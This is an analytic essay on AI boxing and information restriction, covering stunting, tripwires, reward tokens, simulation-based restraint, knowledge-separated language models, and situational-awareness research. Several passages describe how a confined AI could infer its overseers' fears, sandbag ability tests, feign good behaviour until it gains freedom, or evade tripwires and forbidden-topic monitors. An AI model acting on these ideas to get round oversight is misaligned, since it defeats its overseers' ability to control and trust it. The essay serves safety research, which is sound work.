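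Bostrom argued that stunting poses a dilemma, because an AI with too many handicaps is just another piece of dumb software, while one with too few may find a way to overcome them. The danger is greatest if the AI can still improve itself, because it might remove its handicaps. The operators have to choose a level between these extremes without knowing beforehand how few handicaps would be dangerous.

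This dilemma is serious, but it is milder for narrow systems, because software can be extremely useful without general intelligence. In 1997 a computer that knew only chess beat the world champion. People who want superhuman answers in one field may be able to get them from a system that is hopeless at everything else. The dilemma is much worse for a system meant to reason about any subject, because the general ability that makes it useful would also help it get around its handicaps.

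In *Superintelligence 13*, a December 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace asked whether stunting becomes easier or harder if an AI has many abilities that can each have a different level. One participant drew an analogy with medicine, where tranquillisers are good at slowing down a whole brain, but stimulants tend to affect appetite, mood and judgement along with whatever they were supposed to improve. By this reasoning, operators could easily make an AI worse at everything but would find it hard to make it brilliant at chemistry and hopeless at strategy. Another participant thought that a variety of abilities would help, because operators could switch off those a task didn't need.

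A third suggestion was to run the AI a hundred times more slowly than a human brain during tests. It would then take more than three months to do a day of human thinking, which would give people time to study it. However, they would learn little about how it behaves at full speed, which is how its owners would want to sell it.

Grace objected mainly that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, since somebody less careful would eventually build one without them. She allowed that this might be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI could be nearly as useful as a free one or could help people reach a more stable situation. A commenter added that stunting may make the wait more dangerous. If a laboratory announces an impressive AI and rivals know that it is running below its full ability, they can see how much they would gain by relaxing the restrictions a little.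 Each laboratory in turn would face the same temptation until one relaxed them too far.

### What a chemistry file reveals

Bostrom was equally doubtful about withholding information from a capable AI. His example, which Danaher also discusses, is an AI with access only to facts about peptide chemistry. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and their chemistry seems remote from human psychology or computer networks.

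But Bostrom pointed out that a clever reader could use the choice of facts in the file to learn about the state of human science, the instruments people use to study peptides, the technology needed to make those instruments, and even the minds and societies behind the research. If the file describes thousands of slight variants of one hormone and only one version of most others, the reader could infer that the questioners have a special interest in that hormone, perhaps because it affects their own bodies. If every measurement stops at the same decimal place, the reader also learns how precise their instruments are.

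Operators who fill an oracle's knowledge module would therefore have to worry about both the facts and how they selected them. They could try to remove clues from the selection by filling the gaps with invented peptides, rounding the measurements at random and describing every hormone equally often, but this would damage the chemical information they wanted the AI to use.

However, such inferences are more reliable for some subjects than others. A file about peptides may be excellent evidence about laboratory equipment but provide almost no evidence about what would persuade a particular laboratory assistant. Bostrom's argument shows that a narrow subject does not guarantee narrow knowledge, but it leaves open whether a superintelligence could work out everything it would need for a particular plan.

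### A mind that inspects itself

Bostrom argued that even if operators responded by giving the AI no files at all, a sufficiently superior mind could learn a great deal by examining its own source code, which reflects its designers' choices, and the physical characteristics of its circuits.

The part about source code is convincing. A ten-megabyte program contains about 80 million bits, roughly 19 times as many as the first grid of flickering stars in Yudkowsky's story. It is also much better evidence about its makers than a video of a falling rock, since people wrote it for their own purposes. Engineers can delete the comments and replace meaningful names with random ones, but they can't so easily disguise how they divided the problem into parts, which mistakes they guarded against or what they told the program to value.

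Safety measures may be especially revealing, because each one the operators write into the code discloses more about what they fear. For example, any AI that reads a routine for stopping it when it discusses its own release learns that there is somewhere to be released to, and that someone is afraid of this happening.

Evidence from the circuits would be harder to obtain. A program does not normally perceive the chip it runs on, just as a person does not perceive individual nerve cells. It could time its own operations, notice that some are slower than others, and might infer how the machine stores data or roughly how advanced its makers' technology is. But timing requires a clock, and many processor designs would produce similar delays. To learn about the chip in detail, the AI would need instruments, which the operators can refuse to provide.

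Builders can also prevent an AI from reading its own code, as Chalmers's design for minds outside the simulated physics would. This makes self-improvement difficult, so Bostrom's argument is strongest against an AI that rewrites itself.

He added that a superintelligence might work out a lot with no evidence beyond its own existence. It could start with possible laws of physics, favouring simple ones, and consider what planets, living things and societies they would produce. It could then consider how such societies might try to control an AI, and how an AI could defeat them. Danaher briefly mentions this possibility, describing it as deduction or reflection without observation.

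The possibilities multiply, as they do for the designers that Chalmers's inhabitants might imagine. If the AI were left with 100 equally plausible options at each of five stages, it would have ten billion combinations to consider and no observations to help it choose between them. It could not discover English or a guard's name this way, but it might reach conclusions that are true in nearly all of them. For example, anyone who builds an AI wants something from it and is more likely to trust it if it seems helpful. An AI needs very little knowledge of the world to decide to behave well until it has more freedom, and operators can hardly withhold such a general idea.

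### Tripwires and forbidden subjects

A tripwire is a test that shuts an AI down if it crosses some boundary, ideally without the AI knowing the test exists. Danaher lists tripwires for attempts to get through the box, for sudden growth in ability, and for suspicious changes in the AI's internal processing, such as a change in how it represents its goals. An AI that expects an ability test can deliberately do badly on it. Direct monitoring of its internal processing would be harder to fool, provided people understand what they are reading. Bostrom also expected developers to lose patience with tripwires that kept interrupting their work.

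Several members of the reading group thought it unwise to count on an AI not knowing about such tests. One remarked that even the dumbest superintelligence would begin with a clear understanding of everything in the chapter. Another advised people to design safety measures as if the AI were sitting at the table and hearing every word, since it would eventually do its research and find their discussion. Yampolskiy had made the same assumption about his protocol. The assumption is a little too strong for an AI that has never had access to human writing, because it would have to invent the idea of a tripwire for itself, but a cautious operator would not want to rely on that.

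The most detailed plan for keeping an AI ignorant came from another participant in *Superintelligence 13*. The plan blacklists subjects such as weapons, genetics, chip design and structured programming languages. A simpler AI checks everything that enters the box and blurs, silences or replaces any forbidden material. It also monitors the main AI's thoughts, interrupts those that approach a forbidden subject and erases the relevant memories at night. The main AI learns to associate these subjects with fear. If it escaped to the internet, it would not know how to attack a computer, and the participant estimated that a moderately superintelligent AI would need several weeks to learn.

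Someone replied that the ban on programming might be impossible to enforce, because understanding and analysing structure is probably an essential part of general intelligence. Even if the AI could not touch its own code, it might build a better mind from its memories. The participant answered that the monitor would delete anything in memory that resembled a program. For this to work, a simple monitor must recognise every form a forbidden idea can take, including forms that a much more intelligent system has just invented. The AI might also notice that some of its thoughts kept disappearing and infer from the gaps which subjects its operators feared.

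This plan is almost the reverse of Chalmers's. He wanted above all to hide human psychology from the AI, whereas the participant wanted to hide computers from it and give it humanist values and experience. An AI raised this way could not break into a network itself, but it would know how to ask a person to do it.

### Rewards and imaginary simulators

Operators might try to make rebellion not worth the risk for an AI, rather than making the AI unable to rebel. Danaher was particularly interested in Bostrom's plan for an AI that values only "reward tokens", secret sequences of numbers that its operators create beforehand and release one at a time. The first token provides 99 percent of all the satisfaction the AI could ever have, the second provides 99 percent of what is then left, and so on. The operators destroy the tokens if the AI tries to seize them.

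The AI is supposed to believe that rebelling carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next token, and that cooperating carries a risk below 1 percent. If R is the satisfaction still available, and losing the next token also means losing the later ones, then rebellion is worth at most 0.98R, even if it would otherwise secure every future token. The next token is worth 0.99R, so cooperation is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99R, or 0.9801R, from that token alone. The AI should therefore cooperate, even if it knows exactly how the scheme works.

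But the margin is small. If the AI came to think that loyal service also carried a 2 percent risk, rebelling would be slightly better for it. Danaher reports that Bostrom worried the AI might begin to doubt the people who administer the tokens, since they could make mistakes, become incapacitated or lose power to others. The AI might then take dangerous precautions to protect its rewards. Bostrom also doubted that operators could tell whether the AI's work was really good for them, and he mentioned the AI's uncertainty about whether it was in a simulation.

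Bostrom thought that an AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation might be useful. Such an AI may try to behave in whatever way it thinks the simulators will reward, an effect he called "anthropic capture". Even imaginary simulators could restrain an AI strong enough to get through any physical barrier, provided that the AI took the possibility of their existence seriously.

Bostrom takes the idea seriously because an AI at an early stage, which uses only a small part of one planet's resources, would take little computing power to simulate. An advanced civilisation could run enormous numbers of such simulations on a tiny fraction of its computers. If some civilisations do this, most of the early AIs that ever exist may be simulated, and an AI at this stage should consider that it may be one of them.

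How well doubt about being in a simulation restrains an AI depends on the AI's goals. Suppose it values taking over a real world at 1, cooperating in a real world at 0.9, cooperating in a simulation at 1 because the simulators reward it, and rebelling in a simulation at 0. If s is the probability that it is in a simulation, rebellion is worth 1 − s and cooperation is worth 0.9(1 − s) + s. The AI should cooperate whenever s is above one eleventh, or about 9 percent. But an AI that valued a real takeover far more than cooperation would cooperate only if it were almost certain that it was in a simulation, as would the oracle considering an escape from nested virtual worlds.

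One participant in the reading group argued that an AI has better reasons than people do to suspect that it is in a simulation. It knows that it is a program that could run on many machines, whereas people can't be sure that a computer could produce their consciousness. It may also know how to build a convincing simulation, and it may be better than people at predicting whether advanced civilisations would run simulations or ban them.

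But the same knowledge could remove the doubt. If the AI concluded that such simulations required too many resources, or that nobody able to run them would bother, it would have no reason to fear a simulator. The argument could also weaken as the AI acquired more computing power, because simulating it would take more resources. The restraint might therefore fade at about the time when the AI was becoming most dangerous. The AI could not tell whether it was in a simulation by inspecting its own circuits, because a simulation could include circuits that looked right.

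An AI could also remain convinced that it was probably in a simulation and still ignore what people want. A reader asked why anyone should expect anthropic capture rather than "misanthropic capture", since simulators need not share human values. Suppose the AI with modest goals in the earlier example expects 60 percent of possible simulators to reward cooperation and the other 40 percent to reward rebellion equally well. It would then cooperate only if it were more than a third sure of being in a simulation. If the simulators were evenly divided, their rewards would cancel out and the AI would rebel however sure it was. The AI needs some reason to think a simulator would want what its operators want, and they withhold the most obvious reason if they keep it from learning anything about people.

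## 2015 to 2022: capability comes from training on human text

*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) sets out a way to build a machine that starts empty and teach it only what a job requires, rather than remove knowledge from a machine that already has it. Drexler, the engineer to whom Yampolskiy traced the idea of confining superhuman machines, wrote it for the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Bostrom, Armstrong and Sandberg also worked. His scheme was among the last to assume that builders could create intelligence first and add knowledge afterwards. Within five years, the most capable general systems came from training on human text, which develops both at once.

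### An empty learner

Drexler assumed that AI has become able to improve AI, that nobody understands the resulting systems or knows how to make them safe, and that commercial pressure ensures people will use them anyway. A process for improving AI would normally have one system rewrite another and keep the new version if it did better on some tests. Drexler's process instead keeps the version that passes the tests and can be specified in the fewest bits (its minimum description length, or MDL). The tests measure how well a system learns from a set curriculum, so the process should end with a compact general learner.

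Shortening a system removes knowledge because facts take up space. A list of 50,000 words occupies several hundred thousand bytes, and a system that can learn words when taught doesn't need to store any of them to pass a test. It also couldn't work them out for itself. Drexler asked whether its guesses would produce a dictionary of Chinese, English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec, an extinct Mayan language. He expected history, biology and much of chemistry to disappear in the same way, leaving little beyond mathematics, logic and other formal subjects. Shortening would also remove a hidden plan for acting on the outside world, because the plan must contain facts about that world, and nobody would need to find or understand it first.

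Builders would then copy the learner and teach each copy one specialty from material they had checked. Drexler called this "knowledge metering". They could restart each specialist from a fixed state for every task, much as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom would reset their oracle. Drexler's examples of specialists include theorem provers, computer architects and a designer of hypersonic aircraft.

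Drexler admitted that people may find it extremely hard to judge what a system could infer from ordinary knowledge of the world, and that safe specialists might combine into an unsafe whole. He also thought that designing a circuit and planning a strategy lie on the same continuum. The scheme does not restrict the knowledge of the AI that does the distilling, which his diagram labels "Fat AI" and gives unmetered knowledge. He relied instead on starting early, from a saved version that was not yet dangerous.

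He also claimed that the separation of knowledge from learning ability "already holds" in machine learning. A deep learning system may have a compact specification, and training it on gigabytes of data produces megabytes of opaque numbers. This was accurate, and language models still fit the description. But such a system can do nothing useful until it is trained. Drexler distinguished learning from competence, and pointed out that we consider infants intelligent because of their ability to learn. His scheme, however, needs a learner that can become brilliant at a subject by studying little else. Infants are a poor example of this because they become competent by spending years with people and absorbing exactly what the operators of an oracle would withhold.

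### What the proposals took for granted

The proposals made between 2008 and 2015 depend, in varying degrees, on four assumptions:

1. Builders can create intelligence separately from knowledge. Chalmers listed a database of world knowledge as an optional part of a directly programmed AI, the 2012 oracle paper put background information in a removable module, and Drexler's distilled learner has almost no facts at all.
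2. Builders choose what a system knows and can check it. The module depends on this, as do Drexler's audited curricula. Cannell even expected operators to listen to an AI's thoughts as speech.
3. A system is ignorant by default, and knowledge arrives through leaks. Chalmers's advice to minimise input, Yudkowsky's flickering stars and Bostrom's file of peptide chemistry are all about how much a system could learn from a small leak.
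4. Some useful questions require no knowledge of people. The 2012 paper's example was a better bulldozer, and Drexler's was a hypersonic aircraft.

Several authors doubted one or more of these. Cannell challenged the first when he argued that Einstein raised by wolves would have been severely disabled by our standards. Armstrong cast doubt on the second when he warned that people might fail to find an oracle's model of its trainers even with its complete code. Yampolskiy's safe questions don't depend on the first three, because his limit on the damage holds even for an AI that has read everything. But a plan to make a capable oracle safe by keeping it ignorant requires all four. If intelligence depends on knowledge, an ignorant oracle won't be capable, and if builders can't check what an oracle knows, they can't tell whether it is ignorant.

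### Learning by predicting text

A language model is a neural network, which computes an output from an input using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It takes in text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program runs the network on human-written text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable.

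Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, express the probability of a whole text x as a product over its tokens s₁ to sₙ:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

Training increases this product for real text. Equivalently, it reduces the loss, which is the sum of −log p over all the tokens. With base-2 logarithms, the loss on a token is 10 bits if the model gave that token a probability of 1/1,024, and 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of one half.

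The training loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, whatever the reason. A model can lose 10 bits because it has not learned that Rome stands on the Tiber, because it can't multiply 17 by 23, or because it doesn't predict that a character who has just read a cruel letter will cry. Training reduces all these losses by adjusting one set of weights, without sorting the results into facts, skills and insights about people. Operators therefore have no separate knowledge module to disconnect. "Thinking Inside the Box" (2012) could assume such a module because it did not commit to any method of building the oracle, but ordinary pretraining does not produce one.

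Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Co-LMLM* that ordinary pretraining makes knowledge "completely indistinguishable from linguistic and reasoning skills", both in how a model acquires it and how the weights represent it. They had some reason to put this strongly because they were presenting an alternative, but they describe the training method fairly.

Pretraining also goes against Chalmers's advice to keep human texts away from the system. People write nearly all text for other people, usually to inform, persuade, amuse or impress them. A model that predicts a salesman's letter or a witness's evasions well must have learned some regularities in how salesmen and witnesses behave. Early models learned few of these regularities, but models tended to learn more as their predictions improved.

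### The text behind GPT-2 and GPT-3

The AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. Radford and colleagues wanted varied text without the unintelligible pages that fill much of the web, so they collected pages from links on the discussion site Reddit that had received at least three "karma", or points, from other users. They took the points as a sign that people had found a page interesting, educational or just funny. After they removed duplicates, the collection, called WebText, held about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text, about 76,000 times as much data as the first grid of stars in Yudkowsky's story. OpenAI thus relied on human tastes to select its training data, while Chalmers would have had builders keep out anything that revealed those tastes.

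The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model wrote coherent paragraphs and could answer questions, summarise and translate at a rudimentary level without being trained for those tasks. It also repeated itself and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk.

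Radford and colleagues say these untaught abilities arise because ordinary writing contains demonstrations of many tasks. For example, people quote a French sentence and then say what it means, so a model that learns to predict such passages well begins to learn translation. GPT-2's ability to translate French surprised them because they had removed non-English pages from the training data. They later found about 10 megabytes of French still in WebText, or 0.025% of the total. GPT-2 translated French into English better than several earlier systems that had also learned without paired translations, but far worse than the best of them. When translating English into French, it did slightly worse than substituting one word at a time from a dictionary.

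OpenAI had also removed every Wikipedia page from GPT-2's training data, in this case to keep the data from overlapping with its tests. GPT-2 could still name the author of *On the Origin of Species* and the river that flows through Rome, since other pages mention both. But it correctly answered only 4.1 percent of Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine.

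GPT-3, which followed in 2020, had 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, list its sources as follows:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a scrape of the web, after filtering | 410 billion | 60% |
| WebText2, a larger version of GPT-2's collection | 19 billion | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% |
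| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% |

The shares total slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts WebText2 at 20.3 million documents, or 96 gigabytes. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens and drew more heavily on the sources it considered better, so training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the available Common Crawl text.

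People could give GPT-3 a new task by describing it or typing a few examples, without changing any weights. It could unscramble words, use an invented word after reading one definition, and do three-digit arithmetic. Human judges had difficulty telling its news articles from those written by people. After seeing some examples, it also correctly answered 71.2 percent of the quiz-league questions in TriviaQA, more than any earlier model had answered without looking anything up.

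Armstrong had expected technical ability to arrive well before social ability, but GPT-3 could imitate a journalist when researchers still considered three-digit addition an achievement. A model trained on text learns best what appears often in that text, though Armstrong may still be right about a machine for which every kind of task is equally easy to learn.

GPT-3 also showed how little control its builders had once training was over. Brown and colleagues tried to remove from the training text any passages that overlapped with the tests they planned to use. A bug caused the filter to miss some, and retraining would have cost too much, so they could only estimate the effect afterwards, which they judged small for most tests. A more careful team might avoid such a bug, but OpenAI knew exactly which passages it was looking for, whereas operators who wanted to remove everything that reveals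 how people think would have no such list.

### Answering from memory

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, measured how many facts a model stores in its weights. They used T5, a Google model that learns mainly by filling gaps in text. They trained it a little further to answer questions, then tested it "closed-book", with no document to consult. The version with 220 million weights answered 29.1 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly. The score rose to 35.9 percent with 770 million weights, 43.4 percent with 3 billion and 50.1 percent with 11 billion. Extra training on filling in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences raised the largest version's score to 60.5 percent.

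These scores were competitive with those of systems that search a library before answering. The best version of T5 slightly beat the best of those systems on one of the three sets of questions and did somewhat worse on the other two. Roberts and colleagues also checked 150 answers that the scoring program had marked wrong and found that only 62 percent were actually wrong, so the scores understated T5's accuracy.

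They wrote that their model distributes knowledge in its weights "in an inexplicable way", that they could not guarantee it would learn any particular fact, and that they had no explicit way to update or remove one. When uncertain, it produced realistic-looking false answers. Builders of a language model choose its training text, at least in bulk, but they can't inspect the trained model to get a list of what it has learned.

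Asking the model is an unreliable substitute. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that the language model BART had trouble remembering details and answering questions about the details it did remember. An oracle that responds with nonsense when an operator asks about its guards may therefore still have information about them.

*NanoKnow* (2026) tested several sizes of a small open model called nanochat and found that the larger ones answered more questions from memory and gained relatively less from seeing a passage that contained the answer. So a developer who enlarges a model to make it reason better probably also gets one that retains more of what it read. A model trained on human text learns about people during training rather than through later leaks, so developers who want it to lack that knowledge have to filter the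 text or try to remove the knowledge afterward.

None of this proves that reasoning requires all those facts. It shows that one successful recipe mixes the two, and other recipes are possible.

### Superhuman play without human games

The best example of capability without human text is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). The AI company DeepMind gave it the rules of each game but no games by human players, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

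AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. A search program uses these to explore promising lines of play and arrives at better move probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends with some result z, and training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The squared term is large when the network's prediction was far from the actual result. The middle term is large when the network's move probabilities differed from the search's, and the last term, scaled by a constant c, keeps the weights small. A better network makes the search more accurate, and a more accurate search gives the network better moves to copy, so AlphaZero can start with random play and improve without a teacher.

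In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 and drew 72. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero's advantage lay in choosing which positions to examine. During training it also discovered the twelve openings most common among human players, but this doesn't mean it had learned anything about humans, since those openings are probably just good chess.

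AlphaZero is close to the ignorant oracle that the earlier authors imagined. It takes a position as input and outputs a move, and the rules of the game are the only evidence it has received that people exist. It has no information about how to flatter or frighten a chess player who asks it for advice. It also fits Drexler's scheme rather well. DeepMind used one general learning method but trained a separate copy for each game, only on experience of that game, so the copy that beat Stockfish at chess cannot play shogi.

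But AlphaZero had two advantages that are missing for most useful questions. The rules of a game are complete, so a computer can generate unlimited, perfectly accurate practice, and every game ends in a definite result. Operators who want to know which of two drug compounds to test have neither advantage. A computer can finish a game in seconds, but finding out what a compound does to patients takes a clinical trial, and a simulated body accurate enough to replace the trial would be a greater achievement than the oracle. Bulldozer design is easier because engineers can simulate steel and soil fairly well. If somebody can write a formula for how good a design is, a program could practise on designs as AlphaZero practised on positions.

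### Moving the facts out of the weights

Other researchers still trained models on text but restricted what it contained. In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained very small models on simple stories that used only words a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. Models with fewer than 10 million weights learned to write fluent, fairly consistent stories, so basic competence in language doesn't require the whole web. However, larger language models had written the training stories, which means the small models still learned indirectly from human writing. Children's stories are also mostly about what characters want and how they feel, so much of what the models learned was about people, despite the tiny vocabulary.

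*HRM-Text* (2026) reports on a compact recurrent model, which reuses the same layers several times. It trained on 40 billion distinct tokens, while large models now use trillions, and only part of that text came from sources chosen for their factual knowledge. It still did well on competition math problems (MATH) and school word problems (GSM8K). This suggests that a model can reason without an encyclopedic memory, and *HRM-Text* proposes future systems with a small reasoning core and a separate store of facts. The core would still know a fair amount, though, since 40 billion tokens is probably several times as much text as OpenAI collected for GPT-2, and the model also scored respectably on a test of general knowledge.

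*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) proposes separating reasoning from knowledge more thoroughly. Its premise is that real text mixes logical inference with background knowledge. A model would learn to reason by training on artificial tasks that reward success, and would keep its facts in an explicit memory, retrieving a few at a time. The design, which remains a proposal, combines something like AlphaZero's training with something like the 2012 knowledge module.

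A group at Cornell has built working versions of such a memory. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, illustrate the idea with a sentence saying that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio, Corsica, on 15 August 1769 to Letizia Bonaparte. Their model keeps the general knowledge in its weights, for example that a person has a mother and is born somewhere on some date. The particular names, place and date go into a database, and the model learns to request them when it needs them. To discourage it from memorising them as well, training leaves them out of the loss. If M is the set of positions in the text that hold such facts, the loss becomes

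L = −Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁), summed only over positions t outside M.

The model therefore incurs no loss for failing to know Napoleon's birthday.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by having models write short biographies and measuring the share of claims that a trusted source supported. A model with 382 million weights and a database scored 31.9 percent, compared with 14.0 percent for an ordinary model of the same design and size and 34.0 percent for Llama 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion weights. The model with the database did about as well as the ordinary model of the same size on five standard tests of language understanding, and it could forget a fact as soon as someone deleted its database entry.

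Feldman and colleagues later extended the method from Wikipedia to general web text, with a database of about 2.2 billion entries that people can read and edit. This is probably the closest anyone has come to the module that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed, although the Cornell group was trying to make models smaller and more accurate, not to contain them. The group's models all have fewer than 400 million weights, a small fraction of GPT-3's size, so the results are weak evidence about whether the separation would hold in a system capable of difficult reasoning.

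Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, took the blunter approach of replacing the names in the training text with labels such as PERSON184. A label stays the same within one document but has no connection to other documents, so the model can follow who did what without accumulating facts about anyone. When a user asks a question, a program replaces the names in it and then restores them in the answer.

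These models answered factual questions little better than chance without a document to consult, but did better than ordinary models of the same size when given one. A model with 1.7 billion weights correctly answered 56.7 percent of questions about a passage, against 49.8 percent for its ordinary counterpart. When Cohen and colleagues supplied Wikipedia passages found by a search program, the models without names also declined to answer more often than ordinary ones, which is sensible when the evidence is poor. At least in this experiment, removing stored facts improved the use of supplied ones. However, the largest model had only 3 billion weights, and the team trained every model further on each kind of test.

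The renaming was also incomplete. Cohen and colleagues estimate that it missed 10 to 13 percent of names, and a description such as "the 44th President" can identify someone without a name. The researchers kept pronouns, dates and numbers because the text would have made much less sense without them.

The larger problem for boxing an oracle is that these methods are designed to keep general knowledge, which includes how people behave. A novel with every name replaced by a label still shows jealousy, flattery and gratitude. Zhao and colleagues leave general knowledge in the weights because it applies across many contexts, and knowledge of how people respond to threats and kindness applies almost everywhere. An oracle built this way might not know who its guard was, but it would know a good deal about how guards behave, which is the kind of knowledge that mainly worried Chalmers. The methods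 might do better at hiding the oracle's hardware and makers, since facts about those depend heavily on the names of chips and companies.

### What remains of the technical oracle

General language models, which first learn from enormous amounts of ordinary human writing, now lead in mathematics, the subject where ignorance of people should be the smallest handicap. Whether a theorem is true doesn't depend on who wants it proved, and a program that checks formal proofs gives a result as definite as the end of a chess game. Drexler expected even his most thoroughly distilled learner to retain mathematics. Someone reasoning from AlphaZero in 2017 might well have predicted that the best system for mathematics would never have been trained on any English text.

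One possible reason is that text supplies worked solutions, hints about which methods suit which problems, and a record of which questions mathematicians have found worth asking, none of which a proof checker can provide. A program that practised on random formal statements would spend most of its time proving things nobody cares about. Another possible reason is that a company selling one model for every purpose will spend its money on that model, and the model will get better at mathematics as it improves overall.

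These explanations have different consequences for information restriction. If text is essential, a prover that knows only mathematics will always be inferior, but if the lead comes mostly from investment, such a prover may be behind only because less has been spent on it. The evidence so far doesn't settle which explanation is right, because nobody appears to have spent comparable sums on a prover of this kind. *HRM-Text* gives some support to the investment explanation, but its model still learned from text.

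The assumption that some useful questions can be answered without knowledge of people has held up better than the other three. AlphaZero confirms it for board games, and it is plausible for proofs, circuits and bulldozers. But people can now take such questions to a general model, which often answers them well and was also trained on a great deal of text about people. A specialized system without that knowledge has to compete with the general model on price and convenience, and its operators have to value the restriction enough to pay for it.

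They would also have to decide how to talk to it. In Drexler's design for an engineering system, a separate "chat-and-sketch bot" discusses requirements with the users. Another component turns the results into a formal specification, and the specialists that do the engineering never receive the conversation. Builders could now make something like this by putting a language model in front of a narrow program trained on chemistry or mechanics. The narrow program might have as little knowledge as Chalmers wanted, but the language model would have extensive knowledge of people and would write everything the users read, so restricting the narrow program's knowledge would not prevent the language model from deceiving them.

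Operators could leave out the interface and write the specification themselves, the way a chess program's user enters a position, but they could then ask only questions they already knew how to state formally.

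## 2023 to 2026: what language models know about their hardware, makers and tests

A language model's training text describes data centres, AI companies and the tests that developers run before a release, so its operators can't expect it to be ignorant of them. They might still hope to keep it ignorant of its present circumstances, such as which machine is running it, who is typing, and whether the conversation is a test. For example, if someone asks which of two drug compounds to test, the model can take for granted that laboratories exist and that companies evaluate models on chemistry. But it has to work out from the message whether this person is a chemist who will act on the answer or an evaluator who will only score it.

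Early authors had little need to separate general knowledge from knowledge of particular cases, because an AI that had never heard of people could not know about a particular person either. Operators mostly cannot control a language model's general knowledge, but researchers can measure whether the model can use it to work out facts about its own situation.

### Facts about itself

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances in which it is running. In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). As *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes the tasks, a model has to report facts about itself, such as what data it learned from, recognise text it wrote, and identify the setting in which it is running. It also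 has to follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge, which might require one answer from a language model and a different one from a human.

*AI Awareness* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest models of early 2024, scored far above chance on the dataset. Developers have replaced that model several times since, so the result is a historical baseline. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a critical review, objects that scores on the dataset correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, and may therefore partly measure general ability. This is a fair criticism of the dataset as a psychological instrument, but the correlation also suggests that more capable models will usually know more about themselves, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep an oracle ignorant.

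The questions have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) still used the items about testing and deployment, but checked whether the models predicted the dataset's text suspiciously well.

Companies now publish some of the hardware details that the early authors wanted to hide. According to the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which the blogger thezvi summarises in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google trained the model on TPUs, its own AI chips, and the model's knowledge stops at March 2026. Google published the card months after that date, so Argon could hardly have learned these facts from it. But Argon could have read that Google trained earlier Gemini models on TPUs and guessed correctly that it was trained on them too.

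A guess like that identifies only a type of chip. A model may run on different chips from those used to train it, and a large service runs many copies at once. To signal to a nearby device through its processor's activity, a model would need to identify the machine it was on and what was near it, and no model card lists that. A model working as an agent, with permission to run commands, can look up the processor, clock and files of the computer it is using. That computer is usually separate from the one that computes its answers, so the agent's information about its own chips still comes only from text it has read.

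### Looking inward

Bostrom expected a superior mind to learn a great deal from its own source code, but a language model normally has no access to its weights. If it has some other access to its own workings, it should be able to report things about itself that an outsider with the same evidence can't.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to do the same from records of the first model's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain.

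*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers a more mundane explanation. Two models with different training may differ in what they predict well, so one can be better at predicting itself without any introspection. The same paper asked models about language, for instance whether a sentence is grammatical, without training them for the task, and compared their answers with the probabilities they assign to sentences. If a model can access its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match another model's, but the paper found no such advantage.

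A smaller experiment shows how a model can acquire a fact about itself that nobody wrote down. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to begin its replies to 500 questions with words drawn at random from a list of 50. They then asked what its first word would be, a question that had not appeared in training. After training, the model predicted its own first words better than it had before. The paper's explanation is that the model learned to connect a prompt with a word, and gives the same word when someone asks about that prompt. The model therefore probably did not learn this fact by observing itself.

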